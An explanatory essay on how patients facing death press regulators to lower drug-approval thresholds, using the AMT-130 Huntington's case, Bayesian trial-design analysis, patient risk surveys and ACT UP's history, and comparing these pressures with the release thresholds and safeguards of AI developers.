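# How people with urgent personal stakes press for lower safety thresholds, in medicine and in AI

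## What a safety threshold is and who wants it lowered

A safety threshold is the level of evidence or protection that a product or capability must reach before its release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies one to every new medicine, and companies that build advanced AI models apply their own to those models. People who face death or the loss of a child often want the threshold lowered. Since the 1980s, patients have won several changes in how the FDA approves drugs, and AI developers now face similar demands.

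Nathan Wilmoth has Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that destroys brain cells over many years. No approved treatment slows it. It killed his mother, and his eldest daughter has inherited it. The family wants AMT-130, an experimental gene therapy from the Dutch company uniQure, which surgeons inject deep into the brain through small holes in the skull. In September 2025, according to Reason's *Huntington's patients shouldn't need the FDA's permission to take risks* (2026), uniQure reported that over three years the disease had progressed about 75 percent more slowly in patients on the higher dose than in similar untreated patients. The untreated patients were an external control, a comparison group taken from a research database outside the trial. Late in 2025 the FDA decided the data were not enough. Nathan's wife, Heather Thurgood Wilmoth, wrote in *Guest Voice*, a column on a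 Huntington's news site, that the family would be happy with any slowing, even at Nathan's stage, and that they also want the treatment for their two children and their friends.

A year later the drug was still not available. The FDA had accepted uniQure's application and set 1 May 2027 as its target date for a decision, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. Acceptance only starts the review, and the agency has not concluded that AMT-130 works. Differences between the treated patients and the comparison group could account for some of the apparent benefit.

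### How a drug reaches patients in the United States

A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. *An Examination of the Right to Try Act of 2017* (Zaich, 2019) describes two disasters that shaped this rule. In 1937 an untested drug formulation killed more than a hundred people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe. But a drug could still go on sale if the agency did not respond within sixty days, and nobody had to show that it worked. Around 1960 a sedative called thalidomide caused an epidemic of birth defects. The FDA had refused to approve it, but the manufacturer had already given more than two and a half million tablets to some 20,000 Americans for "clinical testing", with almost no follow-up. In 1962 Congress closed the sixty-day loophole and required "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective.

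Before any human takes the drug, the developer now files an application with animal toxicity data, manufacturing details and a plan for the study. The FDA has thirty days to review it. If the risk to participants is unreasonable, the agency can impose a clinical hold, which stops the study, but it rarely does.

The FDA's *Step 3* page describes the three phases of human testing that follow. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people for several months to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and lasts as long as two years. It adds safety data but is too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 tests that in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and the larger numbers also reveal side effects that are rare or slow to appear. About 70 percent of drugs get past phase 1, a third of those get past phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent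 of the remainder get past phase 3. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three. Zaich puts the time from discovery to approval at ten years or more, which is longer than many of the people waiting for a drug have left to live.

What counts as substantial evidence is partly a matter of interpretation. The statute refers to "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and under FDA regulations the controls are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials. The statute also lets it accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and in February 2026 two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would be the default. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*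 (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

Draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) lists what could serve as confirmation: trials in a related disease, results from other drugs of the same class, knowledge of the biological mechanism, or records of how the disease progresses without treatment. The change is smaller than it sounds, since the FDA had already approved many drugs on one trial and the draft calls for the single trial to be especially persuasive. Still, the agency moved its threshold without a change in the law, which matters to anyone trying to move it further.

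After the trials, the company applies for approval and FDA staff review the data. For some products, typically the first of a new class, the agency also convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. The FDA usually follows the vote but does not have to. Patients can testify at these meetings, and a patient representative often has a vote. The FDA has tentatively planned a committee meeting for AMT-130. uniQure is seeking accelerated approval for it, a faster route for serious diseases that leaves part of the proof to a later trial.

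### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator can approve a bad drug or withhold a good one. Requiring more evidence makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, because evidence takes years to gather and some drugs that work fail a strict test.

Suppose, using made-up but realistic numbers, that 1,000 drugs enter a final trial and 100 of them work. The trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, and a useless drug passes by luck 2.5 percent of the time, which is the usual statistical limit. Then 90 working drugs pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones. These false positives make up a fifth of the drugs that pass. If the regulator requires a second trial of the same kind, fewer than one useless drug gets through on average. But the number of working drugs that pass falls from 90 to 81, and every patient has to wait for another trial.

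The answer depends a good deal on the starting odds. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, a single trial lets through 450 good ones and about a dozen useless ones, and a second trial seems much harder to justify. The FDA follows this reasoning in its June draft. It cautions that the usual limit may be too lax for a single trial of a drug that had little chance of working to begin with, and says it may accept a weaker result when earlier knowledge or confirmatory evidence is strong.

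Neither calculation settles how many useless drugs it is worth approving to avoid withholding one good one, and officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. The victims of a bad drug are visible. Gonsalves and Zuckerman (2015), in *Will 20th century patient safeguards be reversed in the 21st century?*, list the American disasters, from contaminated vaccines at the start of the century to the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infertility and deaths in the 1970s. Each one led to a stricter law. But a patient who dies while a good drug is under review dies of the disease, and nobody can identify the particular people the drug would have saved. Nobody even knows that there were any until the drug turns out to work.

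This asymmetry is real but easy to overstate. Thalidomide's harm was visible because the injuries were so unusual. A drug that doesn't work is harder to notice. A Huntington's patient who takes it gets worse, as Huntington's patients do, and neither the family nor the surgeon can tell that the operation achieved nothing. Only a comparison with untreated patients can show it. So the FDA's insistence on good controls guards against an error nearly as hard to see as the harm from delay. In his Reason article, Jeffrey Singer accepts that scientists have legitimate questions about whether AMT-130 is safe and effective, but argues that informed patients and their doctors should be free to decide anyway.

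### How AI developers set release thresholds

Advanced AI models go through no comparable process. No US statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, although the federal government gained influence over releases in 2026, in one case through export controls. Developers largely set their own safety thresholds. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since revised them.

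Each follows much the same scheme. The company names a few capabilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and describes the level of each at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. It then tests its models against those levels. For biology, testers may ask the model about laboratory problems that usually take an expert to solve. They may also compare plans for a task made by novices using the model with plans made by novices using only the internet. Specialists also spend days trying to get the model to give dangerous help.

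All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody can run the decisive experiment of testing whether amateurs with the model produce a weapon. Developers therefore sometimes act on suspicion. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added biology safeguards to a Claude model because it could not rule out the danger.

A company whose model reaches such a level can still release it to everyone with stronger safeguards. These usually include a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. Alternatively, the company can offer managed access, which gives the capability only to vetted users under conditions, or it can delay the release. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text.

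The regulator's two errors also occur in AI safeguards. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for beneficial work or serious harm, so a classifier strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will also stop some researchers who study poisons to treat poisoning. A harmless request that the system blocks is a false positive. It corresponds to a good drug that the regulator withholds, and is about as hard for outsiders to see.

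Otherwise the two systems differ a lot. A drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it works, whereas a model goes on the market unless the developer's tests suggest that it is dangerous. The FDA does not profit from the drugs it approves, but an AI developer judges its own product and loses business while it waits. The developer can also rewrite its own threshold, so a campaign for looser rules may need to persuade only one company. A failed drug mostly hurts the patient who chose to take it (thalidomide, which injured children in the womb, was an exception), while a misused AI model may hurt people who never used it.

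### Who wants the threshold lower

A desperate beneficiary is a person who faces death or grave loss soon, and who could gain from a product or capability not yet judged safe enough for general release. Nathan Wilmoth fits the definition, and so does Heather, because losing a husband or a child is a grave loss. A young adult who carries the Huntington's gene but may stay well for decades is a harder case, because the loss is not near. The definition requires only that the product might work. It excludes many people who want the threshold lowered for other reasons. In public debate, people tend to group four kinds of people together as "patients".

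Patients and their families live with the disease and would live with the results of the treatment. Until the 1970s they had almost no part in drug approval (Grossman, 2015, *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient in Twenty-First Century*). Now they testify, and the FDA consults them during its reviews. In 2024 the Wilmoths told the agency their story at a listening session.

Advocacy organisations turn such stories into campaigns. Grossman counts about 400 large disease-focused nonprofits in the United States at the start of the 1990s and more than 1,000 by 2003, some of them with money from drug companies. For AMT-130, advocates delivered two petitions with more than 48,000 signatures to the FDA, and supporters sent over 11,000 messages to Congress, according to *With the ‘worst’ FDA head out* (Serbin, 2026), a post on the blog of an advocate who carries the Huntington's gene. Organisations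 also have to think of patients ten years from now, who will need to know whether the drug works, while a family with a dying member has less reason to do so.

Companies profit from approval, and uniQure wanted what the Huntington's families wanted, but sometimes a company's own threshold keeps a patient from getting a drug. In 2013 Andrea Sloan, a 45-year-old lawyer with advanced ovarian cancer, asked BioMarin for an experimental drug it made. The FDA was willing to allow it. BioMarin refused, saying that it would be "unethical and reckless" to supply the drug outside a trial at such an early stage, and did not change its decision after more than 230,000 people signed a petition. Another company eventually gave Sloan a similar drug, on condition that nobody name the company, but her cancer had advanced and she died soon afterwards.

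Politicians also take up the cause. They can win grateful supporters by doing so, and they will never have to take the drug themselves. In March 2026 the FDA told uniQure that its data were insufficient and that it might need a new randomised trial, according to HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure*. Some patients in that trial would undergo sham surgery, an operation that imitates the real one without delivering the treatment. Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican, was soon investigating the FDA's rejections of rare-disease drugs. "It just appears that they're looking for excuses to say no," he said, as quoted in BioSpace's *Senator Ron Johnson Launches Investigation Into FDA Rare Disease Rejections*.

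Outsiders can't easily tell which of the four gets results. In June 2026 the FDA reversed its position and agreed that uniQure could apply for approval with its existing data. Advocates credited their campaign, but Makary and Prasad had both left the agency by then. Bell (2026) reported in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* that some analysts saw the decision as a sign of more flexible leadership. Both the campaign and the change in leadership may have contributed.

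### The routes of pressure

People who want a lower threshold have taken several routes, four of them in medicine and three in AI:

- Patients organise to change the approval rules for a whole class of drugs, as AIDS activists did in the 1980s.
- They campaign for a single drug while the FDA is deciding on it.
- They persuade legislatures to pass right-to-try laws, which let certain patients take unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission if the maker agrees.
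- Families and doctors arrange bespoke therapies, each designed for the mutation of one patient or a handful of patients.
- Patients, families and researchers press AI developers to loosen the biology safeguards that block their work.
- Some patients and relatives ask nobody and use AI on their own to look for a treatment.
- Advocates of faster AI development count the people who will die before AI finds cures, and treat those deaths as the price of caution.

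## Why a dying patient accepts risks that a regulator refuses

A patient and a regulator can agree on every fact about a drug and still disagree about whether the patient should take it, because they have different things to lose. One can measure this difference in expected life-years, by multiplying the years a person might gain or lose in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results.

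### The patient's calculation

Suppose a treatment has a 10 percent chance of giving a patient 30 more years of life, a 30 percent chance of killing the patient immediately, and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing. For a patient with one year left, the chance of a long life adds an average of 0.10 × 30 = 3.0 years. The risk of immediate death subtracts only 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 years, because the patient has just one year to lose. The treatment therefore increases the patient's life expectancy by 2.7 years.

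If a person with 40 years left could gain only two more from the same treatment, the expected gain would be 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 years and the expected loss 0.30 × 40 = 12 years, for a balance of −11.8 years. People in these two positions can belong to the same family. Nathan Wilmoth has much less to lose from experimental brain surgery than the daughter who inherited the Huntington's gene, because she may have many healthy years before symptoms begin.

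The dying patient would still gain on average if the treatment were much more dangerous. Even if it killed everyone it failed to save, the balance would be 3.0 − 0.9 = +2.1 years. But the gamble stops being worthwhile if the benefit is small. Many drugs for advanced cancer add months rather than decades, and a 10 percent chance of six extra months adds only 0.05 years on average, less than the 0.3 years lost to the risk of death. So the calculation supports gambling on a possible cure, but not on just any unproven drug.

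It also leaves a lot out. A year in bed counts the same as a year of walking, and a patient who wants to live until a grandchild's birth next month could sensibly refuse a 30 percent risk of dying this week, whatever the average. The more serious problem is that for an untested drug nobody knows the 10 percent or the 30 percent. People learn those numbers from trials, and the regulator has to decide how much trial evidence to demand before knowing whether the drug works at all. (Some advocates of faster AI apply the patient's calculation to the whole of humanity, where the probabilities are harder still to pin down.)

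### The regulator's version

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out how strict a final trial should be if the regulator's only aim were to do patients the least harm. They used Bayesian decision analysis, assigning a probability to each possible truth about the drug and a value to the harm each mistake would do to patients' health, then looking for the trial with the lowest expected harm.

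They assume that the drug either works or only causes side effects, each with probability one half. In the trial, *n* patients take the drug and another *n* take a placebo or the existing treatment. If the regulator approves a useless drug, everyone with the disease suffers side effects, a harm of *c*₁ per patient. If the regulator rejects a working drug, everyone goes on suffering from the disease, a harm of *c*₂ per patient.

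The trial does some harm of its own. If the drug is useless, *n* people take it for nothing. If it works, a larger trial keeps everybody else waiting longer, and Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm of that delay at 0.004 percent of the harm of outright rejection for each patient added to an arm. With *N* people suffering from the disease, a chance α that a useless drug passes and a chance β that a working drug fails, this gives:

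expected harm = ½ *c*₁ (*N*α + *n*) + ½ *c*₂ *N* (β + 0.00004 *n*)

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate *c*₁ and *c*₂ from a national study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. For *c*₂, the harm of missing a good drug, they add a disease's deaths to the years people lived with its disabilities, weighting each year by how severe the disability was, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 on this scale, where 1 is death, and prostate cancer scores 0.05. For *c*₁, the harm of approving a useless drug, they apply the same measure to the side effects of medical treatment and use the result, 0.07, for every disease. Missing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad.

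The last step is to find the trial size and the false-positive rate that make the expected harm smallest. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for 25 of the leading causes of death, including these six:

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best false-positive rate | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
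| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.77% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

The usual limit is 2.5 percent for every disease, which on these figures is too strict for 20 of the 25 and too lax for the other five, including diabetes, breast cancer and prostate cancer. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit is eleven times as high. In a trial of 1,027 patients per arm, about 19 percent of working drugs would fail under the 2.5 percent limit, compared with just over 1 percent under the looser one. Keeping the stricter limit would also nearly triple the expected harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise the FDA as too cautious or too lax without saying which disease is at issue.

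The direction of this result is convincing, but the 28 percent figure is much less solid because it depends heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs entering a final trial work. By the FDA's figures, only 25 to 30 percent of drugs that reach phase 3 get past it. With a 30 percent chance that the drug works, the same formula gives a best rate for pancreatic cancer of about 11 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it gives about 4 percent and a trial of nearly 1,700 patients per arm, which is not far from current practice. The best rate depends about as much on how promising the drug looks before the trial as on how deadly the disease is.

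The FDA has since published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's description of the starting odds as information from before the study rather than somebody's subjective belief. That helps only if the earlier information is good, and there may be hardly any for a first drug against a rare disease.

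Two other assumptions in the model favour leniency. The first is that a useless drug does no harm beyond its side effects, which ignores the money patients spend on it and the hope they place in it. The second is that the supply of drugs is fixed. If more than a quarter of useless pancreatic cancer drugs could pass, companies would have a good reason to test weaker candidates, and drugs in final trials would be less likely to work.

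The prostate cancer figure is a simplification because it averages over 3.7 million men, many of whom will live for years with the disease. A man whose prostate cancer has spread through his bones has a situation closer to the pancreatic patient's, so a single limit for prostate cancer is wrong for him, just as a single limit for all diseases is wrong for everybody.

### What patients say they would accept

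Researchers can weigh the harms in such a model by asking patients what they would trade, rather than relying on disease statistics. If the life-years calculation describes how patients think, they should accept more risk as their disease advances.

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. Most patients stop walking in their teens, and on average they die in their twenties. In 2018, Peay, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 285 caregivers and 35 adult patients for *Patients' and caregivers' maximum acceptable risk of death for non-curative gene therapy* (2021). Respondents read about an imaginary gene therapy that would slow the disease for about ten years without curing it, but might kill the patient within a week. The risk of death started at 1 in 2,000. For those who accepted, it rose to 10, then 20, then 200 in 2,000. The point at which people refused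 gave a range for the highest risk they would take.

Caregivers would accept an average risk of death of 2.1 percent for a newborn. Among all respondents, the average was 3.5 percent for treatment now, 4.4 percent in the last year of walking well, and 6.3 percent in the last year in which the patient could lift his arms to his mouth. This order matches the calculation. But respondents disagreed a lot. About 35 percent would take a risk of at least 10 percent at the latest stage, while 32 percent of caregivers would take no risk for a newborn.

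The low figure for newborns is odd because people taking the survey were told that very young children would probably benefit most. The interviews in *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, with 17 parents and 6 adult patients, help explain the parents' caution. Most interviewees wanted to wait until the patient was about to lose an ability that mattered a great deal to him. By waiting, a parent keeps the good years the child is already certain to have, and may get a safer treatment later.

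Peay, Fischer and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 263 people in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, and report the results in *Re-evaluating acceptable risk of death from gene therapy* (2025). The average acceptable risk of death had hardly changed, at 2.4 percent for newborns and 5.4 percent at the latest stage. At the time of the first survey, a death from Duchenne gene therapy was still hypothetical, according to *Newly Published Study Evaluates Patients' and Caregivers' Acceptable Risk from Gene Therapy* (2025) by Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, a patient advocacy group. The group sent the new American results to the FDA while the agency was reviewing a Duchenne gene therapy.

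In *A Community-Engaged Approach to Quantifying Caregiver Preferences for the Benefits and Risks*, Peay, Hollin and colleagues (2014) reported an earlier survey in which 119 Duchenne caregivers looked at 18 imaginary treatments and picked the best and worst feature of each. A feature's score was the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Stopping the muscle weakness scored +0.88, nearly twice as much as five extra years of life (+0.46). A risk of sudden death from an irregular heartbeat scored −0.79 and a risk of a disabling stroke −0.72. A drug that stopped the weakness could therefore make up for either risk but not for both together. These parents valued what their sons would be able to do more than how long they would live, so a calculation in life-years leaves out most of the benefit they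 wanted.

The life-years calculation can also overstate how much risk sick people will accept. By that calculation, a patient with five years left should accept up to a 75 percent risk of death for a cure that would give them twenty. *Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson's disease* offered patients a gamble between a cure and sudden death. Of these patients, 38 had Parkinson's and 49 had multiple system atrophy, a fatal brain disease that progresses faster. The abstract gives a median acceptable risk of 1 percent for multiple system atrophy and 0.055 percent for Parkinson's. A quarter of the patients with multiple system atrophy would take a risk of 25 percent or more, but another quarter would not go above 0.001 percent. The researchers concluded that a patient's attitude to risk cannot be inferred from the disease or its stage.

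People who already have a tolerable treatment may see little reason to risk a new one. In *Different diseases, different needs*, 80 percent of respondents with Gaucher disease, an inherited enzyme disorder, chose their current care over gene therapy, whatever risk of mild side effects the survey gave for the gene therapy.

The FDA has used such evidence itself, though for patients who were not close to death. Its device centre surveyed 540 American adults with obesity, who chose between hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, side effects and risk of death. The researchers used the answers to build a tool for estimating how much weight loss would justify a given risk. A risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death in return for losing about 10 percent of body weight and keeping it off for five years.

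The agency then reviewed the Maestro, a surgically implanted device whose trial had missed its original target for weight loss. Drug Discovery and Development reported that the FDA approved it after considering the trial, the advice of an outside panel, and the survey, in which one group of patients had been willing to take such risks for the expected weight loss. According to RTI, the research institute that carried out the survey with the FDA, this was the first time a patient-preference study had influenced the approval of a new device. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five completed device decisions that had included patient-preference evidence by 2020, and attributed the slow uptake to uncertainty about how to design the studies. In March 2026 the FDA updated its guidance for companies that want to submit such studies.

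### The case for letting patients decide

Advocates of wider access argue that competent adults have the right to decide what happens to their own bodies, including the right to take a bad bet, so the argument does not depend on patients judging the odds well. *Autonomy, Desperation, and Consent in Experimental Medicine* (Palmer, 2026) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that society may interfere with a person's conduct only where it concerns others. Taking a drug mostly concerns only the patient, but misusing an AI model may harm others. The Prindle Institute's *Do Terminally Ill Patients Have a "Right to Try" Experimental Drugs?* quotes Lina Clark, who founded an advocacy group for people with the fatal nerve disease ALS, as saying that patients are informed and should be able to try these therapies "because we're going to die anyway".

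Critics doubt that the patients are as informed as Clark says. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* separates two errors. A patient with a therapeutic misconception mistakes research for ordinary medical care, and so believes the doctors designed the trial around his or her needs. A patient with a therapeutic misestimation knows it is research but overestimates the benefit or underestimates the harm. How much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on the person. A violinist, for example, would have good reason to care about underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips.

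The life-years calculation shows how large the second error has to be before the treatment does more harm than good. If the dying patient's real chance of 30 more years is 3 percent instead of 10, the treatment still adds 0.6 years on average. At 1 percent the patient breaks even, so someone hoping for a true cure can overestimate the chance by a factor of ten without losing life-years on average. But if the patient has mistaken a few extra months for a cure, the treatment shortens life on average even at a 10 percent chance of success.

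Defenders of autonomy answer that the way to address patients' ignorance is to inform them. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* tested this in a randomised experiment with 154 people who considered taking part in hypothetical trials. Some of them received extra material on the scientific reasons why trials work as they do. Their average misconception score was 24.9, against 30.9 for those who did not receive it, but the two groups were about equally willing to take part, at 52 and 56 percent. This suggests that misunderstanding was not the reason people were willing to volunteer. I would be cautious about this result, though, because the trials were imaginary, the groups were small, and considerable misconception remained after the teaching.

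Better material also helps only people who read it. Palmer's mother, a judge who knew consent law well, refused to read the consent form for an experimental treatment when she fell ill. She feared that asking questions would annoy the doctor and that she would lose her chance at the treatment. People who do read the forms often understand only part of them. *Challenges in informed consent decision-making in Korean clinical research* cites a meta-analysis of thirty years of studies, which found that 52 to 76 percent of trial participants understood what they had agreed to, depending on the item. The risk of side effects was among the items they understood least.

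Palmer replies that critics apply this worry inconsistently, because they let desperate patients volunteer for trials, whose purpose is to help future patients. If those patients can consent to research for the good of others, Palmer argues, they can surely consent to a treatment meant for themselves. This is a good argument against the claim that desperate people cannot consent at all. It is weaker against the present system, because an ethics board must find a trial's risks reasonable before patients are asked to consent. Palmer's proposals are modest and would suit either setting. Patients could have a short waiting period and time to consult an adviser with no stake in the treatment, and doctors could ask them what they would advise a parent or child to do.

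Even a fully informed patient can be worse off for trying a drug that doesn't work. Its side effects might ruin three of the patient's last twelve months. In the 1980s and 1990s, more than 20,000 women with advanced breast cancer underwent gruelling bone marrow transplants outside trials. The oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, whose objections Palmer reports, points out that the transplants proved no better than standard chemotherapy. Taking one experimental drug may also make a patient ineligible for a trial of a better one, and if enough patients take drugs outside trials, nobody finds out which drug is better.

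The legal scholar Richard Epstein objects that the FDA judges drugs by their average effect. He argues that a drug that does worse than a placebo on average may still help some people, so the poor average shows only that most patients should not take it. This would be a strong point if doctors could tell beforehand which patients would respond, but they usually can't, so the average is the best estimate each patient has. Palmer's answer to the concern about a shortage of trial volunteers is harder to dismiss. Palmer argues that denying dying people every other way to get a drug so that they will enrol in trials uses them for the benefit of others and makes their consent less voluntary.

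The argument from autonomy is weaker for parents, because they are risking their child's life rather than their own, and a boy treated at four may grow up to disagree with the choice. In the 2018 Duchenne survey, caregivers and adult patients did not differ significantly in the risk they would accept, but with only 35 patients the survey could easily have missed a difference.

Peay, Hollin and colleagues accept that advocates' moving testimony may not represent most families, and they offered their survey as a better guide. Yet they recruited largely through an advocacy group, and their respondents were 92 percent white and mostly college graduates, with almost half reporting household incomes above $100,000. Pfizer and Solid Biosciences, which were both working on Duchenne gene therapies, helped to fund the research programme behind the 2018 survey and employed some of its authors. The survey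 largely missed the families least connected to advocacy, though none of this makes its answers false.

This hardly matters for a patient who wants permission to take an unapproved drug, because patients can decide for themselves whether to take it, even if their attitude to risk is unusual. Approval, however, affects what doctors recommend and what insurers pay for, and once a drug is on the market, few patients will agree to a trial in which they might get a placebo. The third of caregivers who would accept no risk for a newborn would then have to decide with whatever evidence the bolder families had accepted.

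## How AIDS activists changed the rules of drug approval

People with AIDS were the first patients to change the FDA's rules for a whole class of drugs. Supporters of laetrile, an unproven cancer remedy, had mobilised in large numbers in the 1970s, but Grossman concludes that they had no direct effect on federal drug regulation.

AIDS mostly killed young adults, and it had no approved drug until 1987. Gregg Gonsalves, an AIDS activist at the time who later taught at Yale, writes in The Nation essay *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that close to 400,000 Americans died before effective treatment arrived around 1996. In the mid-1980s, people often died within a year or two of diagnosis. Like the patient with one year left in the life-years calculation, they had very little to lose by trying an untested drug.

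The FDA moved quickly on the first such drug, AZT. In September 1986 researchers stopped its main trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. The FDA let the manufacturer supply the drug to more than 4,000 people before approval, and approved it in March 1987 after a three-and-a-half-month review. The evidence of benefit came from that one trial of 281 patients (Davis and Abraham, 2013, *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*). Nobody knew the best dose, how long people should take the drug, or what it would do to them over several years.

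That same month, activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. Before their first national protest, members prepared a handbook of more than forty pages on drug law and approval procedures so that any protester could explain what the FDA should do differently, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). Biostatisticians taught some members how to evaluate clinical trials.

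On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, to demand faster research and approval, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. The David Wojnarowicz Foundation's *ACT UP Holds Up FDA* reports that they shut the agency down for the day and that police arrested 176 of them. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones, one reading "I got the placebo". ACT UP said it did not want drugs released without proof of safety or efficacy, and was "simply asking the FDA to do it quicker".

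The protesters had particular drugs in mind. In 1987 an FDA advisory committee had recommended against approving ganciclovir, a treatment for a viral infection that blinded many people with AIDS, and the agency had set very strict conditions for early access to another drug, trimetrexate. But no new drug against HIV itself was awaiting approval at the time of the protest, so the FDA was not the main obstacle to treating the virus. Gonsalves now accepts much of this. He writes that the drugs entering trials did not work well enough, so ACT UP also pressed the National Institutes of Health for better research.

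### What the new rules allowed

Before 1987 a patient who could not get into a trial had almost no legal way to take an unapproved drug, because the FDA made exceptions only occasionally and case by case. In May 1987 it issued a general rule called the treatment IND (for "investigational new drug"). Companies could now supply an unapproved drug to seriously ill patients who had no satisfactory alternative and could not join a trial, and could charge them for it. The evidence had to show only that the drug "may be effective", as long as controlled trials were in progress or complete. Eleven AIDS-related products reached patients this way, and the FDA later approved all of them, according to its list *HIV/AIDS Treatment INDs Allowed to Proceed*.

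A second rule, which the FDA issued eight days after the demonstration, changed approval itself. A company with a drug for a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease could apply for approval after phase 2, without large phase 3 trials. FDA staff would advise on trial design early, and reviewers could consider how severe the disease was and whether patients had any other treatment. In effect, other drugs could now follow the route that AZT had taken as an exception.

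The parallel track gave patients access even earlier. In 1989 activists and federal officials persuaded the maker of ddI, a drug related to AZT, to give it free to patients whom AZT had not helped and who could not enter the ddI trials. Those trials were still in phase 2. The government made the parallel track a formal policy in April 1992. About 12,000 people then received another drug, stavudine, through it, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*.

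The fourth change, accelerated approval, concerned surrogate endpoints, which are laboratory or imaging measures used in place of how patients feel or how long they live. The FDA had long accepted surrogates that doctors already trusted, such as blood pressure, since a drug that lowers it will probably prevent strokes. In 1991 the agency approved ddI on weaker surrogate evidence, before the phase 2 trials had finished. The main surrogate for AIDS drugs was the CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys.

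In December 1992 the FDA turned this approach into a general rule. A drug for a serious or life-threatening illness could go on sale if it improved a surrogate that was only "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if the trial failed or the company did not carry it out. Robert Temple, a senior FDA scientist, later said that the rule "specifically accepted a lower than usual standard".

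Congress also passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act that year, which funded faster reviews without changing the standard of evidence. Drug companies would pay fees for each application, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. By 1997 it was to review 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within twelve. The FDA's median review time fell from 13.9 months in 1993 to 6 months in 2008 for priority drugs, and from 27.2 months to 13 for standard drugs.

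Critics suspected that industry money had made reviewers lenient. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. This explains why reviews got faster, but it does not show whether reviewers had become less careful. The law also required the FDA to maintain its own spending on drug reviews even when its overall budget was tight, which left less money for other work, such as monitoring the side effects of drugs already on sale. Between 1992 and 2000, the number of staff outside drug review fell from 7,736 to 6,571.

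### How much of this was the activists' doing

BIO (2022), the biotechnology industry's lobby group, says HIV patients drove the creation of accelerated approval. Davis and Abraham think such accounts give patients too much credit and the industry too little. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to cut regulation, and in 1985 the FDA reduced the amount of trial data companies had to submit. In July 1988, three months before the demonstration, Vice-President George Bush asked the agency for a rule to speed up drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening diseases. The protest may have sped up the October rule, but the FDA had already been working on it for months.

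The rule was also not quite what activists had asked for. The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force wanted the FDA to expand the 1987 access programme instead, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*. The task force feared that testing might stop once a drug was on the market.

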